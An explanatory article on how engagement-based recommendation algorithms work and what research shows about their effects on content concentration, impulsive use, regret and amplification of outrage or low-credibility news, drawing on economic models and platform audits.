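# Recommendation algorithms, engagement and the quality of what people watch, hear and read

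## What is engagement ranking, and what would a lowest common denominator be?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), suggest the next video on YouTube and build playlists on Spotify. According to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon launched the first large and widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the method only in the 2010s. Most of them now order what people see by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, plays, likes, shares, replies and return visits. An engagement ranking system predicts how much a user will engage with each item and shows the items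 with the highest predictions first.

Critics say this practice pulls culture towards a lowest common denominator. Economists were debating a version of this argument, about television, decades before feeds existed. The complaint combines several claims that can be true or false separately, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a feed works.

### How a feed is built

The largest catalogues contain hundreds of millions of items, and no company can apply its best model to all of them each time somebody opens an app. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, attribute the usual two-stage design to this problem. In the first stage, candidate generation, simple rules or models that need little computation cut the catalogue down to a few hundred items. This stage is crude but important, because the ranking model can only rank the items it receives.

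In the second stage a more expensive model predicts, for each candidate, how likely the user is to take each of several actions. The predictions rest mainly on past behaviour: roughly, how people similar to this user responded to items similar to this one. There is plenty to go on. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million of them. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into a single number:

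score(user, item) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, or a predicted amount such as minutes watched, and each w is the weight the company gives it. Documentation of X's ranking code on Mintlify shows the formula in this form, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting an author, so a post ranks lower when a block is likely. The sum can include both probabilities and amounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post, interprets X's weights as adding 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

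Models learn the probabilities from data, and people choose the weights. In Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Engineers cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020, after the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Platforms usually adjust the ranking further after calculating the sum, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

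How much hangs on the choice of target is easiest to see with two made-up videos competing for the same slot.

| | Chance of a click | Minutes watched per click | Expected minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank video | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Documentary | 0.05 | 15 | 0.75 |

If the score is the chance of a click, the prank ranks first, with four times the documentary's score. If the score is expected watch time, the documentary ranks first. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time around 2012. If the score combines the two, with these numbers the prank leads only if one click counts for more than one minute of watch time. Ranking by watch time doesn't inherently favour documentaries. If the prank's maker stretches it so that people who click stay for four minutes, its expected watch time rises to 0.80 minutes and it ranks first on either measure. The predictions also vary by viewer.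 For someone with a 0.15 chance of clicking on the documentary, its expected watch time is 2.25 minutes, far more than the prank's.

Both of these targets are counts of behaviour, so using them means treating behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists use the term revealed preference for a preference inferred from what a person does, and stated preference for one the person reports when asked. Netflix originally recommended the films it expected a user to rate highly on a five-point scale. Such a rating is a stated preference, though a limited one. The industry has since moved towards behaviour, partly because there is more data on it. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs or surveys because completed views were orders of magnitude more numerous.

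Behaviour is useful evidence because it avoids the ambiguity of rating scales and records what people do rather than what they would like others to think they do. Narayanan objects that clicks and swipes capture quick, automatic reactions. A TikTok user may swipe past a doctor recommending a flu shot and linger on an angry video that they later regret watching. According to Gamba and colleagues, research has not yet settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction. But behaviour and survey answers can conflict. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys of its users to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". The first successful model held back objectionable posts, but people then opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

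### The argument from television

Peter Steiner published perhaps the earliest economic model of programme choice in 1952. It assumes that viewers watch only their favourite type of programme and that each station seeks the largest audience it can get. Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup (2006), in *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting*, illustrate the model with 700,000 people who want a game show and 300,000 who want opera. The first two stations both air game shows, because half of the larger group is still more than all of the smaller one. Minority tastes are served only as the number of stations grows. If 70% of the audience wants rock, 20% country and 10% opera, country gets a radio station only when there are four, and opera is guaranteed one only when there are ten.

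This duplication is wasteful, but it is not quite a lowest common denominator, since the majority gets what it likes best. Beebe (1977), in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, showed how one could arise. As Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005) explain in *The media and advertising*, Beebe rejected the assumption that viewers switch off when their favourite is not on. People settle for second best, and their second choices may overlap far more than their first.

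In a simple example, one channel has 100 potential viewers. Forty like football best, 35 like drama and 25 like documentaries, but all of them will put up with a bland quiz show. The quiz would draw all 100 viewers, while football, the most popular first choice, would draw 40. A channel that sells its audience to advertisers will therefore air the quiz, even though it is nobody's first choice. In *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice*, Streeter uses the term "least objectionable program" for this kind of viewing and describes networks that aim for shared second choices and avoid the more varied first ones.

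An audience count doesn't measure how much people enjoy what they watch. Suppose each viewer gets three units of enjoyment from a favourite and one from the quiz. Football would then yield 120 units in total and the quiz 100, even though 60 people would have switched off. The advertiser-funded channel would still pick the quiz, because more people would watch it.

The result depends on the number of channels. With two channels, both air the quiz and get 50 viewers each, because a channel that switched to football would get only 40. Anderson and colleagues reach the same outcome in a similar example. With three channels, each would get only 33 viewers from the quiz, so one does better by switching to football. The other two then share 60 viewers, so one of them does better by switching to drama, which has 35 fans. Spitzer, in *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves*,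 reports the same tendency in Beebe's fuller calculations, where more competitors and a wider spread of tastes both lead to more varied programmes.

A personalised feed is in effect a separate channel for every viewer. It can show football to the 40, drama to the 35 and documentaries to the 25, and keep all 100 watching what they like best. Feeds can also serve very small audiences. Narayanan observes that his town, Princeton, New Jersey, is too small to support its own food account, yet TikTok can find the occasional video about its restaurants from accounts that mostly cover other things. A system that chooses separately for each person does not need the quiz show, so it is not obvious why it should produce a lowest common denominator at all.

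### Three different charges

There are ways for the quiz show to come back, and they correspond to different things that critics mean by the phrase.

Concentration means that a few titles take a large share of all consumption. It could return if recommenders have too little information about viewers. Imagine that each of the 100 viewers would certainly watch their favourite and would watch the quiz with probability 0.6. A recommender with no information about a viewer has a 0.40 chance of success with football and 0.60 with the quiz, so it does best to offer the quiz, as the single channel did. Offering a favourite works better only when the recommender can identify the viewer's group with more than 60% confidence. Real recommenders' predictions are often uncertain. Narayanan puts the rate at which users engage with recommended posts below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.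 Recommenders also have more data on popular items than on obscure ones and tend to favour the popular ones, which is known as popularity bias.

To establish this charge, researchers would need to compare consumption across the whole audience with and without the recommender. The top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of tweet views, but this figure does not isolate the effect of ranking, because popular authors also tend to become more popular in chronological feeds. Data on individual users is not enough either, because individual diversity (the variety in one person's consumption) can rise while aggregate diversity (the variety across all users together) falls. This can happen if everybody branches out into the same few things.

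Impulse appeal is the pull of content that people keep consuming although, on reflection, they would rather not. The charge that engagement ranking favours such content could be true even if no two users saw the same video. If a viewer will watch a quiz show for as long as a drama, a watch-time score would rank them equally, and if the quiz is a little harder to turn off, it would rank first. Logs of behaviour cannot settle the matter on their own, because they record an hour that someone regrets in the same way as an hour that they treasure. Surveys alone cannot settle it either, because people may describe the viewer they wish they were. Good evidence would compare the behaviour and considered judgement of the same people, and test whether a different ranking changes the gap between the two.

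The remaining charge concerns low-quality content, which has to mean content that scores poorly on some stated measure, such as the credibility of its source, users' ratings or the effort that went into making it. The measure must be independent of engagement, or the charge becomes circular. The claim that low-quality content crowds out good content is also partly about supply. In one mechanism Narayanan suggests, creators whose reach is unpredictable can steady their income by producing in volume, even at lower quality, and hoping that a few items go viral each month. To prove the claim, researchers would have to show that the ranking changed the mix of content that people see or creators make, not just that a platform hosts a lot of junk.

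In practice, one of these charges can easily be true without the others. A superb drama series that half a country watches is an example of concentration, but of nothing worse. A feed of celebrity gossip tuned to one person's weaknesses may be seen only by that person. A recording of rainfall that helps somebody sleep takes almost no effort to produce and leaves no regrets.

### Amplification and its baselines

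Much of the research on feeds reports its results as amplification, which is the extra exposure that an item or type of content gets under one way of ranking compared with a stated baseline. The result depends on the baseline, so Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, ask "amplified relative to what?" Suppose political posts make up 300 of every 10,000 views in an engagement-ranked feed, 200 in a chronological feed (newest posts first) and 400 in a list ranked by likes. Engagement ranking then amplifies politics by 50% relative to the chronological feed but reduces it by 25% relative to the list ranked by likes.

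The chronological feed is the most common baseline, partly because Twitter made it available. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one, so researchers could later compare the reach of the same politicians' tweets in the two groups. Totals for whole parties and figures for individual members still seemed to lead to different conclusions.

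But newest-first is itself a ranking rule. It favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. It also depends on whom people follow, which is partly a result of earlier recommendations. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate this problem with a simulation in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023). They created 100 accounts with interests drawn at random from the same distribution and gave some of them an unearned boost in the ranking. In each round, users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. When the boost had been constant throughout, they measured no amplification, however strong the boost, because the favoured accounts had already gained extra followers and the chronological baseline contained the same bias as the ranking. If the earlier rounds had been fair, a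 large boost would have shown up as roughly four times the exposure. When the boost had been strong in the past but was weak in the present, the favoured accounts appeared to be at a disadvantage.

Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the size of the distortion on an actual platform is unknown. Its direction is more useful, because it shows that a chronological baseline can hide years of favouritism.

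Users' own behaviour also complicates the comparison. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) relays a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts: rankings reflect preferences learned from users, so a difference in content may not come from the algorithm. One response is to hold behaviour fixed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of X in which each software-run account had a political persona from the start and browsed both the ranked and the chronological feed under the same instructions.

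A chronological baseline hardly makes sense on YouTube or Spotify, where a list of every new upload would be useless. Stray and colleagues mention a standard textbook algorithm or an earlier version of the platform's own as alternatives, but consider neither natural or impartial. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes using content the user has agreed to see as the baseline. Rather than compare feeds, *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) counts a topic as amplified if the people who consistently consume it place little value on it. This definition is much closer to the charge that ranking appeals to impulse than to a measure of reach, so two studies can both report "amplification" and measure different things. For plainly harmful material, Lum and Lazovich would use no baseline and count how many people see it.

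## Why can people spend longer on a feed that serves them worse?

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of how impulse appeal could arise. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Like the host, the people who run the platform in the model mean well, and their only mistake is to assume that users want whatever they choose.

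### A session with two selves

In the model, a user consumes items one after another, and two selves share control over when to stop. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just consumed. If that item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that the user would otherwise have spent on something worth W.

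While the reflective self is interested it would carry on anyway, so the impulsive self makes no difference. This part of the session lasts 1 + q + q² + … items on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − q), and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of consuming at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), and each costs W. Over the whole session:

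expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what kind of session to expect. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let only p vary.

| p | Items per session | Unwanted items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
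| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate pull does little harm. At p = 0.5, the user sits through one unwanted item per session, and the feed is still well worth visiting. When p is near the top of its range, a small increase adds many more unwanted items. Sessions are longest when the feed's value to the user has fallen to zero, and with any more pull the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

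### Why session length is ambiguous

Suppose engineers test a change to the feed and find that the average session grows from 10 items to 11. The change may have raised p from 0 to 0.5, in which case the benefit has fallen from 10 to 9. Or it may have held the reflective self's interest for longer by raising q from 0.9 to about 0.91, in which case all 11 items are wanted and the benefit is 11. If sessions grow to 19 items, the benefit could be as low as 1 or as high as 19. A bigger experiment that measured only session length could not distinguish these cases. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's sake would have the same problem if it used the same record of activity.

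Session length can mislead even when the impulsive self plays no part (p = 0). If creators stretch out their material so that v drops from 2 to 1.4 while q rises to 0.95, sessions double to 20 items but the benefit falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done.

But the things that give content its pull can also make it better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from 10 items to 11 and raises the benefit from 10 to 14. The benefit peaks at about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. Beyond that, sessions keep growing while the benefit shrinks. At p = 0.9 the user consumes 19 items and is no better off than with the 10 items at p = 0. The longest sessions, of almost 30 items, again leave the user with no benefit. A company that maximises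 session length would help users at first, then raise p far past the point where they benefit most.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the benefit if no content has much pull and all of it is worth roughly the same. To find out whether a real platform meets these conditions, its staff need some other kind of information. They could count visitors as well as minutes. Somebody with better things to do, for whom W is 1.2, would visit the feed in the table when p is 0 but not when p is 0.9, so longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign.

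Another option is to make stopping easier. In the model, a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over, and autoplay makes such a chance less likely. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, interrupted short-video viewing in a laboratory experiment with 84 people. Their app periodically displayed the viewer's live image, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen, and they found that these cues helped people stop. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports that turning autoplay off significantly reduced key measures of viewing in a trial with 76 American users. Both results fit the model, but they don't prove that the lost viewing was unwanted, since turning autoplay off also makes it slightly harder to watch an episode one does want.

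### What the model leaves out

The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, which is a judgement about whose wishes should count and not something that data could confirm. It also assumes that items are independent draws from one unchanging mix, so the feed does not adapt in the middle of a session. Users do not change either. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish pull from addiction for this reason, because in models of addiction past consumption alters what a person gets from consuming more. (Whether feeds cause a lasting change in wants is a separate question.)

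Perhaps the most generous assumption is that users foresee how a session will go, which means nobody visits a feed they should expect to make them worse off. Without this assumption, someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.95 opens the app expecting a benefit of 9 and on average loses 9. If they don't learn from this, they may do the same the next day.

### Experiments on self-control

The strength of a real feed's pull has to be measured, because the mathematics cannot establish it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The app also let a randomly chosen group set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. A person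 whose two selves agreed would have little use for such a limit, yet 89% of the group set one, though they were neither required nor paid to. Over 12 weeks, the group's use averaged 22 minutes a day, or 16%, less than the control group's. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

The experiment also tested for habit. For three weeks, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and their use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 8% less than the control group. The model leaves out habit for simplicity, and this matters in practice because a long session today probably makes a long session tomorrow more likely.

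Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, combine these results with an economic model and attribute 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The figure varies widely, from under 10 minutes for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%. The sample was not representative of American adults, and the researchers guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. Short videos have also become far more popular since 2020. More importantly for the argument about feeds, the researchers did not alter anyone's ranking, so the experiment cannot separate the ranking's contribution to those 48 minutes from that of notifications, messages or boredom.

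People can overuse the apps this much and still get a lot out of them. If 31% of the items in the earlier example were unwanted, p would be about 0.82 and the benefit about 5.5. The user would have lost nearly half of what the feed could offer and would still be right to visit. Allcott and colleagues take a similar view. They estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value users get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. But they also found that participants consistently underestimated their future use, so some people may well be visiting when they would be better off staying away.

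### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

If people choose differently when they choose quickly, an algorithm that learns from quick choices may recommend things they wouldn't choose with more thought. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this as predicting one thing while hoping for another. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested the idea using prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations, and gave the recommenders random names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

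When participants had plenty of time, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. When they were hurried, the difference was 3.1 points. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices placed own-group recommendations about one slot above the rest, and the one trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 slots above. The results were less clear in a second experiment with 753 white men, who showed no statistically significant favouritism whether or not they were hurried. The algorithms trained on their choices did, and the gap was again larger after hurried choices (3.3 slots against 1.9).

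Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. Its News Feed learns from quick reactions to posts, whereas its People You May Know feature learns from decisions about whom to befriend, which users say they make more carefully. In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens and rated posts by how much they wanted to see them. Posts that users wanted to see tended to rank higher, but among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the user's own race ranked above the rest. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of ratings ranked nearly as high as other posts in the next quarter up. Agan and colleagues detected no such bias in the friend suggestions, and they found the same contrast between the two systems in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. The two systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, so the laboratory result is clearer evidence about the effect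 of hurry. Neither study measured how strongly junk content attracts people, but both suggest that a ranking system trained on impulsive choices can reproduce impulses that users would not endorse.

### Which sessions people regret

In the model, the two selves disagree only about when to stop, but many people complain about what they watch. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Roughly a third of their goals were to watch less, and about half were to watch different things, for example fewer comedy videos and more educational ones.

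Some researchers try to measure this disagreement by asking people about regret soon after they use an app. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week and asked them to rate their regret after 1,445 social media sessions. How far people thought they had exceeded their intended time predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's actual length, and length mattered little once the analysis included both. Regret was also higher at night, even after accounting for the greater length of night sessions. The model would predict this, because people give up more for an unwanted item when the alternative is sleep. Among the apps, YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret, at 3.8 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and LinkedIn had the lowest, at 1.7.

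The sample was small and mostly students. People also reported their regret and overshoot in the same short survey, so feeling bad about a session could have affected both answers.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the role of recommendations more directly in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*. They captured the phone screens of 17 people every five seconds for a week, used a language model to classify 34,313 of the screenshots, and at the end of each day had participants mark the sessions they regretted. Participants were most likely to regret viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted those sessions slightly more. However, people may turn to recommendations when they are bored or avoiding work, and they might have regretted anything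 they did at those times.

### Can reported regret be trusted?

People may report regret because they have learned that they should feel it. A 2025 study of Instagram users by Anderson and Wood in *Scientific Reports* gives this idea some support. According to NDTV, 18% of participants felt "somewhat" addicted and 5% "substantially" so, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. In a second sample of 824 users, participants asked to think of their scrolling as an addiction reported less control over it and blamed themselves more than those who heard it called a habit. Talk of addiction in the news media may contribute to people overestimating their own addiction, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

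It also matters when people are asked. Guo and colleagues cite earlier psychological research that found that in the short term people feel more regret about things they did, while in the long term they feel more regret about things they failed to do. A survey on the same evening may pick up brief regret about 20 minutes of videos and miss the later regret of someone who never learned the piano.

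One reply is that a general sense of guilt would not explain the pattern of answers. In the data that Ahmed and colleagues collected, only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people. The rest came from the same person regretting some sessions and not others. A stronger reply is that the wish to watch less can be strong enough to act on. The participants who set binding limits on their apps gave up something they would want in the moment, and their willingness to pay for the tool is hard to dismiss as an attempt to please a surveyor. This does not fully answer the objection, because someone who wrongly believes that they are addicted might also pay for a limit.

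Even accurate reports of regret would make a poor target for a ranking system, because regret is lowest when nobody visits. In the example where value rises with pull, minimising regret would also favour the feed with no unwanted items and a benefit of 10 over the one with two unwanted items and a benefit of 14.7. Allcott and colleagues instead call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. They call it merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend.

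## What does engagement ranking amplify compared with other ways of ranking?

To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to change the feed while keeping its users the same. Some have collected two versions of one person's feed and compared them. Others have randomly assigned people to different feeds, or used browser extensions to hide and reorder posts. Most of these experiments concern written posts and many concern politics, so the evidence is much better on political outrage than on recipes or holiday photographs.

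### Anger and hostility on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the engagement-ranked timeline of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person, covering the page so that nobody could read them yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

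Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said which emotions the author was expressing, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated how hostile the tweet was towards the other side and how it made them feel about that side.

| | Engagement-ranked minus chronological, in standard deviations |
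|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average engagement-ranked tweet was angrier than 68% of the chronological ones. A difference of 0.06 would correspond to 52%, which is close to no difference. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their rankings keep people coming back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

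The last two rows only partly support the charge that engagement ranking appeals to impulse. The tweets it chose scored slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, when they should have scored lower if the ranking mainly showed people things they would rather not see. Only the political tweets scored lower, so the ranking probably did better than the chronological feed on everything else. Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the engagement-ranked timeline, so for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

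Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets get shared more, but people who follow angry accounts see angry tweets under any ranking. Comparing two timelines from the same account largely removes this problem, although Twitter's past recommendations had influenced whom people followed. The audit captured each timeline at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects on hostility and on feelings about the other side held for both left- and right-leaning users.

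A ranking that amplifies anger may not amplify extremism. Twitter ran an experiment with about two million users that looked at politicians and news outlets. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reports that the ranking favoured right-leaning accounts over left-leaning ones, but that the researchers found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups.

### Ranking by what people say they want

One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want to see instead of what they click. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to, then made a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained more happiness, less anger, sadness and anxiety, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement-ranked timeline.

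Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so some people evidently do want to see their opponents insulted, even when asked what they want. The new timeline also showed fewer tweets from the other side, and its effect on how readers felt about either group was not significantly different.

This counts against the idea that more careful choices would correct the biases of hurried ones. The Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues fits that idea, since only the feed trained on quick reactions favoured the user's own race. But the pattern was reversed for political groups, and Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate.

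A small change to the simulation greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers gave priority to those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This rule could apply often because ties are common when there are only three possible scores.

These simulations reordered only 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. But few people answer surveys, so the platform would have to predict most of the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and universities. One platform reported a typical correlation of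 around 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Even so, five of the seven platforms represented were using such surveys.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders could not change any part of Twitter's complex commercial ranking system. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built their own rankings on Bluesky, a similar network that allows custom feeds, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, which the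 researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme and very prolific accounts. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

The engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, reports 57.3% more political posts after the election, so the higher figure may describe outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If a chronological feed had the same share, 57.3% more would bring it to about 39%.

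Participants' own behaviour barely moved. Those with the engagement-ranked feed did not post, like or share significantly differently from the others. Their perceptions did change, and they came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. They also judged less accurately what others thought of toxic posts. According to Kellogg Insight, they believed their network was less tolerant of such posts than it really was, perhaps because they had seen the arguments that toxic posts start. (The university's press release gives the opposite direction.)

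Experiments with simulated feeds have produced a somewhat different result. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people, in which engagement ranking led participants to overestimate how normal moral and emotional political posts were. This overestimate was linked to stronger intentions to post such things themselves. The Bluesky experiment suggests that people may not act on these intentions, at least within two months. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment took place in the weeks around an election, which are not typical.

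### How a few users can steer everyone's feed

Kellogg Insight also reports that hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic or outraged posts. Yet the system, which was built to predict engagement, showed many of them. One possible explanation, proposed by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, is that people with the most extreme views engage the most, so a ranking that learns from engagement gives their tastes more weight than their numbers justify.

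Ranking posts by total shares can favour a post that most readers are less likely to share than another. Suppose ten of 100 readers are zealots. Each zealot has a 50% chance of sharing a hostile post and a 10% chance of sharing a calm one. Each of the other 90 readers has a 1% chance of sharing the hostile post and a 2% chance of sharing the calm one. If everyone sees both, the hostile post gets 5.9 shares on average and the calm one 2.8, so the hostile post ranks first.

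A perfectly personalised ranking would show the hostile post to the zealots and the calm one to everybody else, but quiet people leave little evidence of their tastes. After seeing 50 posts of each kind, each of the 90 quiet people would have shared an average of 1 calm post and 0.5 hostile ones, far too few to show which kind they prefer. The system then has to rely on other people's reactions, most of which come from the zealots.

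Disagreement can count as engagement too. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports on a study in which replies made up 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized effect on what X's algorithm learned. Democrats often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the feed then showed them more such posts.

Brady's third feed was partly a test of this mechanism. Its users saw less outrage and toxicity than those with the engagement-ranked feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. How much this supports the mechanism depends on how the feed worked. According to Kellogg Insight, it only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts, without assessing their content. If so, the fall in toxicity shows how much those accounts had contributed. However, the press release lists a lower probability of toxic posts among the feed's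 features. If the researchers demoted toxic posts directly, that caused part of the fall.

Platforms have also tried rewarding posts that appeal to different kinds of people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020. In it, comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to a uniform one, with less bullying and more helpful and respectful language.

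### Credible and less credible news

None of this directly tests the claim about low-quality content, because a post's emotional tone doesn't determine whether it is accurate. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) measures quality with ratings of news publishers' credibility, which do not depend on engagement. It studies Reddit's largest politics community, where people post news articles and comment on them.

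Moehring first estimated how much a post's position affects the number of comments it gets. Good posts tend to rise, so comparing the top of the page with the bottom would be misleading. Instead, Moehring used Reddit's published code to reconstruct the ranking score, then compared posts that had just overtaken a competitor with posts that had narrowly failed to. Moving from second place to first increased the number of comments by 43.6%. Moehring then estimated which kinds of publisher each user liked to comment on, and simulated the effect of reordering the top 25 posts.

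| Ranking | Articles the average user comments on, relative to Reddit's ranking | Share from credible publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −11.4% | 79.0% |
| Reddit's own | 0 | 79.0% |
| Engagement, same for everyone | +20.8% | 79.9% |
| Engagement, personalised | +22.8% | 79.0% |
| Engagement with credible publishers only | +16.6% | 90.0% |

On average, ranking by engagement did not change the credibility of the news users saw. Most users saw a modest improvement under the personalised ranking, but 41.3% saw a deterioration, and for some of them the credible share of their news fell by more than ten percentage points. They were mainly people who already commented on less credible publishers. This could matter a good deal if the people who were already reading the least reliable news got more of it, even though there was no general decline or convergence on a common level.

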